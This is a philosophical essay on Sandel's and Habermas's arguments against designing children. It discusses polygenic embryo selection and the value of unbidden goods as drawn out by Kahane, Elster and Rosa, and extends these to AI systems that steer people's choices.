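# Giftedness and the Value of Unbidden Goods: Sandel, Habermas and Futures Optimized by AI

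## The dispute over designing children and how it reaches AI

The ethics of human enhancement concerns how far people should go in improving bodies and minds that are not ill. One of its central disputes is whether parents may choose a child's inborn traits, and what parent and child would lose if they did. The critics' best-known arguments come from Michael Sandel and Jürgen Habermas. Sandel argues that parents who design a child stop treating life as a gift. Habermas argued that a designed person can no longer see herself as the sole author of her life. Both had genes in mind, but their arguments depend on what happens when somebody's deliberate choice replaces chance, and AI systems now make or steer many choices unrelated to DNA, such as what a child studies next or whom an adult meets.

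### Two critics of design

Sandel is a political philosopher at Harvard who criticizes liberal theories that try to keep questions about the good life out of politics. He came to genetics through the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush. At a public debate in 2004, transcribed in Pew Research Center's *The Pursuit of Perfection*, he admitted that he had only just begun to learn about the subject. He published his case as an essay in *The Atlantic* in April 2004 and expanded it into a book in 2007. In *The Case Against Perfection*, Sandel argues that something about enhancement would remain objectionable even if a society made it safe and open to everyone. He calls this the drive to mastery, the aim of deliberately controlling what was given or left to chance. He thinks it weakens humility, the sense that our responsibility has limits, and solidarity with people who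 had worse luck.

Habermas, who died on 14 March 2026 at the age of 96, was the most influential German philosopher of the postwar decades. Most of his work concerns public argument and the conditions under which people can settle common rules by giving each other reasons. His book on genetics was published in German in 2001 and in English in 2003 as *The Future of Human Nature*. He concludes that a person who learns that someone else designed her traits may no longer feel that she is the sole author of her life or the equal of whoever designed her. He makes an exception for preventing grave illness, because parents can presume that the child would later agree.

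Sandel locates the problem with designing children mainly in the designers, while Habermas locates it in the designed child. Sandel rejects the common objection that design takes away a child's autonomy, because no child chooses her own genes, with or without a designer. The objection also cannot explain any unease about adults who enhance themselves. A woman who takes a drug to sharpen her own memory has no outside designer, yet she may still be seeking mastery.

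### Therapy, enhancement and two kinds of eugenics

Both critics accept medicine, so both need to distinguish therapy from enhancement. Therapy restores or protects health. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) sets out the standard usage of "enhancement" as a biomedical intervention that improves human form or functioning beyond what health requires. The distinction depends on how a technology is used, so the same ankle surgery is therapy for an injured cyclist and enhancement for a healthy one who wants to win.

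Growth hormone shows how hard it is to separate treatment from enhancement. Doctors first gave it to children whose bodies made too little. Sandel recounts that parents of healthy short children then asked why it should matter whether a boy is short because of a hormone deficiency or because his parents are short, since he suffers the same taunts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later approved the hormone for healthy children in the shortest one percent.

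Philosophers have tried several ways of distinguishing therapy from enhancement. Some leave the distinction to the medical professions, whose conventions shift with their market. Others count a treatment as therapy if it returns a patient to the normal range for the species, but vaccines can raise resistance above that range, and almost everyone regards them as medicine. Still others require a diagnosable disease. All of these approaches leave some cases in dispute, but raising the expected intelligence of a healthy child is not one of them, and Sandel and Habermas mostly rely on cases like it.

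The other piece of background is eugenics, the project of breeding better people. In the first half of the twentieth century it was often state policy. Some thirty American states passed laws for sterilizing people whom officials judged unfit, and Nazi Germany sterilized around 400,000 people. Liberal eugenics keeps the aim of better offspring but lets parents choose, without a single design imposed by the state. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, whom Sandel quotes, calls "state neutrality" its distinguishing mark, and would let parents add only capacities that leave the child's choice of life open. The libertarian Robert Nozick imagined a "genetic supermarket" in which no central authority decides what types of people there will be. The bioethicists Allen Buchanan, Dan Brock, Norman Daniels and Daniel Wikler argue that the old eugenics went wrong by putting its burdens on the weak and the poor,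 and that a program that shared benefits and burdens fairly could be permissible or even obligatory.

Sandel answers by comparing two sperm banks. A philanthropist founded one in 1980 to improve the human stock with the sperm of Nobel laureates. The other is a commercial firm with no such mission, but it looks for tall, college-educated donors with dimples because its customers ask for them. Sandel thinks anyone troubled by the first bank should be equally troubled by the second, since both make children into products of design. A defender of liberal eugenics can reply that coercion was the worst part of the old eugenics, and that its absence changes a great deal. Removing coercion seems to make the wrong less grave, but it doesn't settle Sandel's question of whether any wrong remains when parents choose freely.

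### What parents can buy in 2026

The two technical ways to choose a child's traits are embryo selection and gene editing. In embryo selection, a clinic makes several embryos by in vitro fertilization (IVF), tests them, and transfers the one the parents prefer. In gene editing, a laboratory changes the DNA itself. Editing an embryo, egg or sperm cell is called germline editing, and later generations inherit the change.

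Companies sell embryo selection to parents, but ordinary clinics don't offer germline editing. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV, and a Chinese court sent him to prison the following year. In the United States, Congress passed a budget rider in 2015 that bars the FDA from considering applications to try germline editing, and has renewed it repeatedly.

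Clinics have tested embryos since the early 1990s, according to ASRM's *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026), an opinion from the ethics committee of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine. At first they looked for single-gene disorders, such as cystic fibrosis. Height, intelligence and most common diseases depend on thousands of genetic variants, and companies use a polygenic score to test for them. To calculate it, researchers compare the DNA of many adults with their traits, estimate a small effect for each variant, and add up the effects of all the variants an embryo carries. For example, a variant that raises height adds between a tenth of a millimetre and one millimetre per copy, writes Porneso (2026) in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*.

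How much do parents gain by picking the top scorer? That depends on the number of embryos, on how well the score predicts, and on how much siblings differ, which is less than strangers do: the genetic variance among siblings is half that of the population. Let r² be the share of a trait's variation that the score explains. The expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo is then roughly

gain = e(n) × (r / √2) × SD

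where SD is the trait's standard deviation (15 points for IQ) and e(n) is how far, in standard deviations, the best of n random draws lies above the average. For five draws e(n) is 1.16, for ten 1.54, and for twenty only 1.87, so extra embryos soon stop helping much.

The statistical geneticist Sasha Gusev simulated this model in The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. The polygenic scores for IQ available in 2022 explained 4.9% of the variance, and Gusev assumed that such scores could explain at most 14%. At that ceiling, selecting the best of ten embryos gains about 6 IQ points. One person's results typically differ by more than that, 8 points, between two tests a month apart.

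Even this is too generous for most couples, because many transferred embryos never lead to a birth. Klausner, Revital and colleagues (2026), in *PEStimate*, proved that estimates which ignore such failures, or which simply plug in the average number of births, come out too high. They were modelling disease, but the point carries over to IQ. Applying the formula with their assumption that half of transfers succeed gives these expected gains:

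| Share of IQ variance explained | Ten embryos, no failures | Five embryos, no failures | Five embryos, half of transfers fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.9% (scores of 2022) | 3.6 points | 2.7 points | 1.5 points |
| 14% (Gusev's ceiling) | 6.1 points | 4.6 points | 2.6 points |
| 20% | 7.3 points | 5.5 points | 3.1 points |

The bottom row is based on roughly the accuracy that developers of newer commercial scores report after correcting for the noise in short intelligence tests. So a couple with five embryos might expect a gain of between one and three points.

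Karavani and colleagues (2019), in *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility*, estimated that selecting embryos with the polygenic scores of that time would add an average of about 2.5 IQ points or 2.5 centimetres of height. In the large families they checked, the child with the top score for height was usually not the tallest. Live Science's *Will parents soon have the power to decide how tall or intelligent* reported from the same study that a selected child's IQ could be nearly 20 points above or below the prediction. The scores are also less accurate for people without European ancestry, because most of the adults in the underlying research were European.

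The numbers for disease look better, partly because of how people state them. In ASRM's example of type 1 diabetes, selection cuts the relative risk by 35%, but the disease is so rare that the absolute reduction is 0.12 percentage points, or one case avoided in roughly 830 children. The benefit grows when the family's risk is high. In one case from Klausner and colleagues, a parent has schizophrenia, and selecting among about four embryos lowers the child's risk from 7.95% to 6.43%. In another, a couple already has a child with type 1 diabetes and both parents have high scores, and selection cuts the risk by about half, from 4.45% to 2.24%. I would not call that trivial, and neither critic's argument is aimed at it.

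Four American companies, Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus, sell polygenic selection, and at least two of them test for intelligence, according to Martschenko and Trejo (2026) in *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*. A cycle of IVF costs tens of thousands of dollars, and the testing adds thousands more. Martschenko and Trejo, who want regulation, say the leading companies are American because the United States has no rules for the practice. ASRM (2025) announced on 8 December 2025 that the technique was not ready for clinical use. Its ethics committee places selection for traits such as height or intelligence outside reproductive medicine, but ASRM's guidance to doctors is not law.

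Britain, Germany and France prohibit polygenic selection, though Martschenko and Trejo note that loopholes remain. PET's *Genetic screening of embryos may not lead to smarter babies* explains that British law allows embryo screening only to keep children from inheriting serious diseases. But a lawful test can produce far more data than the clinic needs, and some British couples have asked for the raw data and sent it to an American company to have their embryos ranked. In *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, Ishii (2026) recommends that policymakers consider prohibiting the practice, possibly with a later exception for serious diseases that begin late in life.

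This is far from designing a child. The parents choose among a few embryos produced by chance, and most of what the child becomes stays open. The companies still sell the test as "choice over chance", a slogan that ACMG's *Polygenic Risk Score Testing Embryo Selection*, a statement by American medical geneticists, criticizes. The test's weakness does not answer Sandel's objection, which is to the disposition behind it. But to test Sandel's and Habermas's arguments on a case of strong control over a human life, we have to look beyond the fertility clinic.

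### From genes to AI

An AI-optimized future is one in which AI systems choose or strongly steer most outcomes in a society to score well on stated aims, such as health, exam results, reported satisfaction or profit. The people who set those aims may not be the people whose lives change. Fertility medicine already does this on a small scale. Bonhomme (2026), in *Can AI help improve the chances of a successful IVF pregnancy?*, reports that some IVF clinics use AI to select sperm and embryos, although some fertility experts doubt that it will lead to more births. Waters, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *The False Promise of Polygenetic Risk Scores and Genetic Screening*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, object that opaque systems are taking over judgments once left to human conscience.

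Three changes would carry the arguments about genes over to the wider society.

1. AI predicts what was unknown. Sandel has a case of this kind himself: if tests could foretell everyone's health, people with good prospects would leave the insurance pool and premiums for the rest would soar. Nobody in that example has designed anybody. The prediction is enough.

2. AI chooses what was left to chance. A school could let a system pick each pupil's classmates, and a dating service could do the same with partners. The person on the receiving end is then in something like the position of the designed child, except that genetic design happens once, before birth, while this kind of steering continues for years and someone could still change it.

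3. AI shapes what people want. This has no close parallel in embryo selection, where the parents' wishes come first and the score only ranks the embryos. A recommendation system learns a user's tastes from what she clicks on, and what it shows her also alters those tastes. It can then score well by satisfying wants that it helped to produce.

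## What it means to call life a gift

Sandel's case against designing children rests on the idea that life is a gift. In the *Atlantic* essay, Sandel argues that to appreciate this "giftedness", we must recognize that our talents and powers are "not wholly our own doing", however hard we work at them. We must also recognize that not everything in the world is "open to whatever use we may ...".

The statement about our talents describes where they come from and is hard to dispute. A violinist may practise for ten thousand hours, but she did not choose her ear or her hands. The statement about use seems to be normative, meaning that it is about how we ought to behave. In *Human Enhancement and the Giftedness of Life*, Hauskeller (2011) tries reading it as a description too, but finds that this reading fails. If it means only that some things will always lie beyond our power, nobody needs to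 ask whether we ought to do them. So it must mean that we ought not to treat certain things however we please, and that claim needs a justification.

Even Hauskeller, who defends Sandel, admits that the origin of our talents does not supply that reason. Nobody made the wind either, but we see nothing wrong with using it to drive a windmill. Sandel would need a further premise, such as that we should not tamper with what we did not make, but he accepts medicine, which routinely does so.

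Sandel's description would also stay true in a world full of enhancement. A girl whose parents selected her genes for musical talent did nothing to produce that talent. An adult who enhances himself relies on judgement and skill that he did not entirely create. As Hauskeller puts it, it takes talent to create talent. Enhancement could at most make people forget that the description is true, and the claim that it would do so is a prediction about psychology.

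An earlier version of the definition has a phrase that might close the gap. In *What's Wrong with Enhancement*, a working paper for the President's Council on Bioethics, Sandel (2002) wrote that our talents are not wholly our own doing, "nor even fully ours". He left the phrase out of the *Atlantic* essay and restored it in the 2007 book. If a woman's talents are not fully hers, perhaps she may not do whatever she likes with them, just as a tenant may not knock down the walls. But the phrase suits a loan better than a gift, and Sandel does not say who else has a share in her talents, as a landlord has in the tenant's home.

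The same paper discusses hens in battery cages, which suffer because they want to roam. Suppose engineers could remove the gene behind that wish, so that the hens were content and laid more eggs. Sandel thinks that if this still disturbs us, the reason must be that even animal life is not ours to master without limit. The case separates the claim about use from questions of effort or credit. But someone could object on the hen's behalf that a hen with no wish to roam has lost part of a hen's life, and that objection doesn't depend on the idea of a gift.

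### Pete Rose and Joe DiMaggio

Sandel's best evidence that we already value giftedness comes from baseball. Pete Rose, as Sandel describes him, had no great natural gifts and excelled through determination. Joe DiMaggio played with seemingly effortless grace. Fans admire both. Sandel asks which player would disillusion us more if we learned that both had taken performance-enhancing drugs.

The drug would spoil Rose's effort, because people admired him for working for every hit and a drug is a short cut. With DiMaggio it would spoil the gift, because the crowd thought it was watching what one unusual body could do by nature. Sandel thinks the damage to the gift goes deeper, since the point of sport is excellence, not striving. Nobody believes that a mediocre basketball player who trains harder than Michael Jordan deserves a bigger contract. Sandel even calls enhancement "a kind of high-tech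 striving", which makes it oddly close to Rose's way of playing.

Other people have the opposite intuition. In the debate transcribed in the President's Council on Bioethics' *What's Wrong with Enhancement* (2002), the columnist Charles Krauthammer objected that enhancement skips the effort. He compared it to Rosie Ruiz's "win" in the 1980 Boston Marathon, when she skipped most of the course. The contrast between the two players is also less sharp than Sandel makes it. In its later report, the Council described DiMaggio as swinging the bat "effortlessly or seemingly effortlessly", and the qualification is fair, because a swing like that takes years of practice.

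The example shows that we admire people for things they did not earn, but it supports a limit on use only inside sport, where players and spectators care about natural talent for its own sake. Surgery is different because the patient mainly wants the operation to succeed. In *Beyond Therapy*, which partly answers Sandel, Kass (2003) denies that a drug to steady a neurosurgeon's hand would be cheating.

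### Malaria and the difference between given and gifted

Kass, a physician who chaired the council, shares Sandel's dislike of the drive to mastery. But he thinks we cannot use giftedness to decide where to stop, because nature's gifts include "smallpox and malaria, cancer and Alzheimer's disease". We can know that something was given and still not know whether to accept it, improve it by training, control it with medication or fight it.

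Kass would look instead for something precious in what we have been given. He notes that "given" can mean bestowed, but also fixed, as in the givens of a mathematical proof. Each species has a given nature in the second sense. Turning a man into a cockroach would dehumanize him, and Kass suspects that turning him into more than a man might do the same. On this view, the reason for restraint is whatever is good about human life, such as natural procreation or the rhythm of growing up and growing old.

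Sandel had conceded part of this a month earlier. He told the council that we should not accept nature's gifts as they are, and that he only wanted us to give them some weight. The theologian Gilbert Meilaender asked him how to tell when reshaping life is creative and when it is destructive. Sandel replied that there is no general answer and that we have to decide case by case. That makes his claim about use more plausible but much weaker. In the *Atlantic* essay he adds that healing honours nature because it lets a child's natural capacities flourish. This argument depends on the idea of a natural capacity, which brings him close to Kass.

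Hauskeller replies that Kass has confused the given with the gifted. Anything can be given, including malaria, but a gift has to meet further conditions. It must be good for the person who receives it, and she cannot have earned it or had a right to demand it. She keeps it rather than borrowing it, but she ought to take care of it and be grateful. A healthy body can meet these conditions, but smallpox normally can't.

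This deals with Kass's list of diseases, but it does so by first asking whether the thing is good, which Kass said we would have to ask anyway. What does the word "gift" add once we know whether something is good?

Hauskeller argues that calling life a gift adds an attitude of gratitude. A grateful person guards and cultivates what she has, and does not treat it as merely something to improve. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagines a future with music that is to Mozart "what Mozart is to bad Muzak". Hauskeller objects that anyone who thinks this way already regards Mozart as potential Muzak, good only until something better arrives. He is partly right, because people do lose their pleasure in things by comparing them with imagined improvements. But this isn't inevitable, since Beethoven revered Mozart and still wrote his own symphonies.

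### A valued disability, a hated talent and a fortune

Hauskeller mentions the hard case of the actor Michael J. Fox, who called his Parkinson's disease a gift because it had directed him toward what was right and good. Hauskeller accepts that a disease can be a gift if its bearer benefits from it. Yet Fox also set up a foundation that funds research into a cure. If he was right to do both, then calling something a gift does not commit anyone to keeping it. A deaf woman who values her deafness might refuse a cochlear implant, and Hauskeller's account can accommodate her too, because it depends so much on what is good for the person concerned. That standard is reasonable for adults, but parents choosing among embryos cannot ask the future child.

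Sandel faced a similar problem with restless children. He told the council that some gifts "aren't transparent as gifts", and gave the example of a fellow member, the psychiatrist Paul McHugh. He imagined that McHugh's feistiness had been a mere nuisance in the classroom. A teacher might have wanted him on Ritalin as a boy, though his colleagues were glad of the trait in the adult. This is a good reason to think carefully before medicating a child, but it doesn't tell a parent how to decide, and Sandel granted that Ritalin would sometimes be the right choice.

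Hauskeller says that something nobody gave us can count as a gift only if it "really is good or at least appears good" to us. A girl with perfect pitch and quick fingers who loathes the piano has a talent that may be good but doesn't appear good to her. If her own view decides, the talent is not a gift and she may neglect it. If the talent is good whatever she thinks, she ought to be grateful for something that makes her miserable.

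Hauskeller says that we should cherish even gifts we don't much like. That makes sense for a sweater from a grandmother, who would be hurt to find it in the bin, but the girl's talent has no giver who could be hurt. Sandel's view looks harsher, since he writes that artists have an obligation to cultivate their talents. It seems more humane to say that the girl has a talent and not a gift, though this means that someone can be gifted in the everyday sense without having received a gift.

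An inherited fortune should be the easiest case because it has a giver, but it doesn't fit the conditions for a gift well. In Germany and France, the law reserves part of an estate for the children, who can therefore demand it. The bigger difficulty is what counts as taking care of a gift. A prudent heir invests the money to make it grow, and nobody calls that ingratitude, though gambling it away would be ungrateful. If talents are like a fortune, taking care of them rules out wasting them but not increasing them.

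The writer Margaret Visser, quoted in First Things' *Gift and obligation*, gives the receiver even more freedom. She argues that in modern culture a gift belongs entirely to the receiver. The receiver ought to follow the giver's wishes if they are wise, but the giver has no right to insist.

So on Hauskeller's analysis, a gift limits what we may do with it by ruling out contempt and neglect. Some parents who want a better memory for a healthy child may feel contempt for the child they would otherwise have, but others may treasure whatever child they get and simply want to add to her advantages, as the heir does with the money. Sandel needs a reason to think that these other parents are also doing something wrong.

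### Can there be a gift without a giver?

The bioethicist Arthur Caplan, whom Hauskeller quotes, thinks that talk of gifts makes no sense in a secular setting, because gifts require a giver and nature is not one. Meilaender and the legal philosopher Robert George pressed Sandel on this at the council, and Sandel called it an open question. He said that religion was the most powerful source of the view that life is a gift, but he would not say that the view required belief in a giver.

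In the *Atlantic* essay, Sandel writes that the "resonance" of giftedness "reaches beyond religion". According to Paul Lauritzen's review in *Commonweal*, Sandel's book supports this by noting that even strident secularists talk about an athlete's or a musician's gifts. But they may mean only that the talent is beyond anyone's control. Many diseases have been beyond anyone's control too, so this usage gives us no reason to leave a talent alone.

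*Gifts without Givers* (Chastain, 2016) offers a better secular defence by separating being grateful *for* something from being grateful *to* someone. A woman who gets home just before a storm can be glad whether or not she was entitled to arrive dry. If she is grateful, she also has a sense that she was not entitled to it. Gratitude also differs from feeling lucky, because luck is fickle, while we can be grateful for things that support us in bad times. Chastain concludes that calling life a gift is a metaphor, which applies to life what we know about presents, namely that we did not will them, they do us good, and they call for thanks.

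Chastain also borrows an analogy from the philosopher Sean McAleer. You can be grateful that there are heroes without being grateful to a particular hero, just as you can believe that there are spies without suspecting any particular person. But heroes are people who did something, so the analogy shows only that gratitude can lack a particular target. Chastain needs to show that gratitude doesn't require an agent at all, and the storm is a better example of that.

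Hauskeller makes the bolder claim that gratitude for being alive comes first, and that someone who had never felt it could not be grateful to another person. He offers no evidence from child development, and he admits he is unsure whether such gratitude can be taught.

Both religious and secular critics object to gratitude without a benefactor. First Things' *Gratitude*, a religious critique, compares it to "a refund without a payer". Kahane (2011), in *Mastery Without Mystery*, agrees, though he argues from the premise that there is no God. We may feel a special gladness when we receive some great good, but Kahane thinks that calling it gratitude is misleading. If no agent brought the good about, treating it as literally a gift is a temptation to idolatry, because the unbeliever who does so puts a person back into an impersonal universe.

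Chastain's metaphor avoids the charge of idolatry, and people do feel thankful for their eyesight without any theory about who supplied it. But without a giver, there is no obligation. Someone who throws away a sweater from their grandmother wrongs her. Altering a gene that came from nobody may be a mistake, but it is hard to name anyone who could complain of ingratitude. Chastain accepts this consequence and agrees with Sandel's critics that the gift argument against enhancement fails unless religion supports it.

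Believing that life has a giver does not settle the matter either, because a believer still has to work out what the giver wants. William May, the theologian from whom Sandel took the phrase "openness to the unbidden", told the council that the ability to control things is itself part of the gift, so using it need not be impious. Chastain cites Ruiping Fan, who argues that Confucians can regard children as gifts without a general objection to enhancing them.

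Sandel closed his 2002 paper by suggesting that we may have to choose between dropping our unease about enhancement and finding a way to "the re-enchantment of nature". Kahane takes such remarks as a sign that Sandel doubts whether his argument can do without religion. Hauskeller reads Sandel more charitably. He thinks Sandel meant to show that enhancement is unwise, not that it violates a duty to anyone. On this reading, people who stop seeing their lives as gifts are worse off for it, even if the children they design do very well.

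## Unbidden goods: what they are and why they might matter

Sandel could give up the word "gift", which suggests a giver, and keep the phrase he took from May, "openness to the unbidden". That phrase requires only that some good things come to us without our choosing them, as when a woman meets her future husband because she joined the wrong queue at the post office. But people use "unbidden" and "chance" for several different things, and a reason to value one may not be a reason to value the others.

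### Unchosen, unpredictable, random, uncontrollable

An event is unchosen if nobody decided that it should happen, and unpredictable if nobody could have known about it beforehand. It is random if it came from a process like a fair coin toss, which gives each outcome only a certain probability. It is uncontrollable if nobody could have changed it. These properties often go together, but not always. Kahane points out that the sunrise, for example, is unbidden but predictable.

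| Event | Did anyone choose it? | Can anyone predict it? | Is it random? | Can anyone control it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tomorrow's sunrise | No | Yes | No | No |
| The weather in a month's time | No | No | No, it follows physical laws | No |
| The winning number in a fair lottery | No, only the draw itself | No | Yes | No |
| A surprise party | Yes, the guest's friends | Yes, but not the guest | No | Yes, the friends |
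| The sex of a child conceived naturally | No | No | Very nearly | Yes, parents could have used IVF and embryo selection |

The dispute about enhancement concerns cases like a child's sex, which parents once had to accept but can now choose. If they leave it to chance today, the child's sex is still unchosen but no longer uncontrollable. Kahane stresses this difference, arguing that although it is mature to accept what we cannot change, this gives us no reason to accept things we could change.

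### Unbidden for whom?

If a speaker cancels a talk, the cancellation is, in Kahane's terms, unbidden relative to the organizers, because the speaker chose it and they did not. A storm that closes the venue is absolutely unbidden, because it happens independently of anyone's agency.

Kahane concludes that if God exists, some agent is ultimately responsible for everything, including storms, so nothing is absolutely unbidden. In a godless universe, nearly everything that happens is absolutely unbidden. The Moravian Church, a Protestant movement, used to draw lots to settle important decisions, even whether a couple should marry. Because the Moravians believed that the lots expressed God's good will, they saw themselves as following instructions, not as leaving these decisions to chance.

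This works for a God who decides every detail. But some believers hold that God made a world with real chance in it and does not decide when each atom decays. Such a God would have chosen to allow chance without choosing its results. Kahane could answer that God is still responsible for those results, but it is possible to be responsible for a result without having chosen it.

People's choices can also produce things that nobody chose. A traffic jam results from many people's decisions to drive, though none of them intended it. It isn't absolutely unbidden in Kahane's sense, because it depends on what people did, but it isn't bidden either. The same is true of languages and market prices.

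### Kahane's presumption in favour of control

Kahane argues that if no plan lies behind events, leaving something to chance means leaving it to a process without any purpose. A good result is more likely when we control the outcome and aim at something good than when we let things happen. So when we value something, we should try to bring it about if we are able and permitted to. Leaving it to chance would suggest that it doesn't really matter to us. Kahane concludes that for people who don't believe in God, there is "a clear rational presumption in favour of mastery".

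The presumption is strong, as an example from medicine shows. A doctor who tossed a coin to choose between two antibiotics, when she could quickly test which one worked, would seem not to care about her patient. But the argument assumes that aiming at a good makes it more likely, and that the good is worth the same however it comes about. These assumptions may fail outside medicine. People have at least four reasons for valuing what nobody planned, and some challenge these assumptions more than others.

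### Goods that we spoil by aiming at them

In a 1981 article, *States that are Essentially by-products*, the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster described states that "can only come about as the by-product of actions undertaken for other ends". Trying to produce such a state prevents it. Elster returned to the idea two years later in his book *Sour Grapes*, where he gave spontaneity as an example and also discussed insomnia. Because many of these states are desirable, people keep trying to force them. Elster calls this "excess of will" and regards it as a form of hubris, which brings him close to Sandel.

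Here Kahane's assumption that aiming helps is false. A man who tries hard to fall asleep is less likely to do so. But he doesn't have to leave his sleep to chance, because he can read a dull book, and his wife can turn down the heating. Similarly, a host cannot order her guests to be spontaneous, but she can choose them well and seat the shy ones next to the kind ones. Elster's point rules out direct attempts, usually by the person who wants the state for herself, but other people can often plan for it successfully. Elster's point also has little bearing on genes, since a girl with a fine musical ear doesn't lose it because her parents aimed for it.

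### Things that resist the will

Sandel fears that the drive to mastery will leave us with "nothing to affirm or behold outside our own will". Kahane thinks this confuses mastery with wilfulness, but he finds in it the sound idea that what is real is what lies outside the will and resists it. He traces this idea to Fichte and Freud, among others. The novelist Milan Kundera wrote that our lives become more real as their burden grows heavier. Kahane's example is a spoiled child who gets every wish at once and loses sight of the fact that the world still resists his will as much as ever.

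Resistance is not always good. Kahane also quotes Jean Améry, who survived Auschwitz and wrote that nowhere else was reality "so real". The spoiled child lacks a true sense of where his own power ends, and he can acquire it without suffering much.

Kahane thinks people can appreciate the limits of their control without leaving things to chance. Nobody can change the past or make two and two equal five, and people who try to master something soon find out how hard it is. Couples who go through IVF to help their future child run into these limits far more than couples who conceive easily. One reply on Sandel's behalf, in an essay published by IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, is that enhancement might make people feel that they control everything even though they don't. This could happen, and Kahane admits that technology may dull our sense of limits. But parents can keep that sense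 without leaving their child's health to chance.

Kahane accepts that other people's wills are one kind of resistance that should restrain us. We often ought to let people make their own choices, even bad ones. A father who could secretly steer his grown daughter into a better marriage has good reason not to, and holding back wouldn't suggest that he doesn't care about her happiness. His reason is that the choice belongs to her, and that reason would apply just as much if her choices were entirely predictable.

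### Rosa on the uncontrollable

The sociologist Hartmut Rosa works in critical theory, the tradition to which Habermas also belonged. In *Unverfügbarkeit* (2018), published in English as *The Uncontrollability of the World*, Rosa argues that modern people try to bring more and more of the world within their reach, and that this makes the world recede from them. His publisher, Residenz Verlag, describes the fully available world as "a silent one" in its summary of the book, *Unavailability*.

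Rosa calls the opposite condition resonance. In the interview *Tuning Back to the World* (2026), he explains that something affects a person, she finds that she can respond, and the exchange changes her. She cannot make this happen at will, and if it does happen, she cannot control how it will change her. Rosa says that he twice went to a Pink Floyd concert full of excitement and felt no resonance at all.

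According to *Control Everything* in the Los Angeles Review of Books, Rosa and his translator considered translating the German title as "unpredictability" but settled on "uncontrollability". The distinction matters because a listener may know every note of a symphony and still be moved by it. Rosa also doesn't think resonance is simply random, since time pressure, competition and fear make it unlikely, and a society could reduce all three. His example is someone rushing to catch a plane, who has to ignore even the person she might have fallen in love with.

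This makes his claim more modest than the book's title suggests. A promoter may control the hall, the sound and the lighting, but not whether the audience is moved. If resonance requires only that the response be beyond control, then parents could select a child's genes and still have a resonant relationship with her, because they could not select how she would respond to them.

Games, which Rosa also uses as an example, are harder for Kahane to deal with. A football fan badly wants her team to win, but if she bribed the referee to make sure of it, she would destroy what she wanted. So the value of a good can depend on how it comes about, and the fan can refuse to fix the match while still caring about the result. Kahane might reply that she wanted a fair win all along, which nobody can get by fixing the score. That is true, but he would then be accepting that some goods require us to leave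 the outcome open. Conversation and falling in love are probably among them. A cure for malaria is not, because the patient wants to recover and loses nothing if the doctor makes certain of it.

### What planners don't know

Someone who aims at the good also has to know what it is and how to reach it. The economist Friedrich Hayek made the lack of such knowledge central to his case against economic planning, and it matters in biology too. Kahane notes that the genetic lottery exists because it generates variation more effectively than asexual reproduction does. Variation is useful when nobody knows what conditions are coming. In the 1840s, many of the Irish poor lived on a single variety of potato. Farmers grew each crop from the tubers of the last, which made the plants almost genetically identical, so a blight that could kill one could kill nearly all of them. If parents all selected the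 same few traits, they would create a milder version of the same risk.

This is the most direct reply to Kahane because it starts from his view that outcomes are what count. If chance turns up good things that planners would have ruled out, then a person who cares only about results should leave some room for it. She would do so because she doubts that anyone can pick the best outcome in advance, not because she is indifferent to the outcome.

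The case for leaving genes to chance for the sake of variety weakens as knowledge improves. No one would leave cystic fibrosis to chance for that reason. Variety also benefits populations more than individuals, and its usefulness to the species does little for a child who inherits a bad combination of genes. Planners who know the limits of their knowledge could also produce variety deliberately, which Kahane would regard as another exercise of mastery.

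### Surprises that a system arranges

Suppose an airline's AI system seats a woman next to a stranger because it predicts that they will get along. She doesn't know this, and the two become friends. The meeting was unbidden relative to her. It was not absolutely unbidden, even though no employee ever thought about these two passengers, because the airline set up the system to bring such meetings about. Does the system itself count as an agent? Rosa told his interviewers, Cosenza and Gifuni, that AI raises the question and that he was still looking for a new concept of agency. He connects agency with will and desire. But even if the system has neither, the meeting still depended on what the airline wanted.

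Elster's reason holds up best in this case. The woman was trying to get to Lisbon, not to make a friend, and the system arranged the meeting as a tactful host arranges a seating plan. The effect might wear off if she learned that all her encounters were arranged this way, because she could start watching herself for signs of the intended friendship.

The meeting can still put her in touch with something outside her own will, as long as the stranger is free to find her dull. Kahane says other people's wills are enough for this, so the event need not be absolutely unbidden. An artificial companion that always agreed with her would leave her closer to the spoiled child.

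Rosa's reason holds only if the woman consents to the change. She cannot control how the friendship will change her, but Rosa adds that resonance involves a transformation "that I consent to", not a random one that others impose. A new friend who gets her interested in sailing meets that condition. If the airline had chosen the stranger because she was likely to pick up his expensive habits, it would be trying to control how she changes without her consent.

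The argument from planners' ignorance mostly fails here. The system may well have information that she lacks, and so introduce her to people she would never have approached. But it will avoid seating her beside anyone it rates as a bad match, even when the rating is wrong, whereas a seating plan drawn up in order of booking would sometimes put them together.

### Rosa on AI and discretion

None of the books, journal articles or book chapters listed in Rosa's *Publikationsliste* (2026), which runs to May 2026, has AI in its title. He does discuss AI in his latest book, *Situation und Konstellation* (2026), where he is mainly concerned with people who have to carry out a system's decisions. Rosa distinguishes acting, which takes judgement and some discretion, from merely executing rules or decisions made elsewhere. He grants that robots and AI can execute better, faster and more reliably than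 people, but he argues that where execution replaces judgement, discretion disappears and the capacity for judgement withers. He told Corriere della Sera (2026) that a teacher who gives a bad mark must be able to see herself as morally answerable for it, and that otherwise it would be better to leave the job to machines.

Benoît Labourdette (2026), in *Displaced Resonance*, is more hopeful about AI. He argues that generative systems open up a further kind of resonance, which he thinks helps to explain ChatGPT's success. Rosa's remarks about screens suggest otherwise, since he describes someone at a screen as facing the world from outside instead of taking part in it. ChatGPT's success doesn't settle the matter, because people also make heavy use of things that don't resonate with them.

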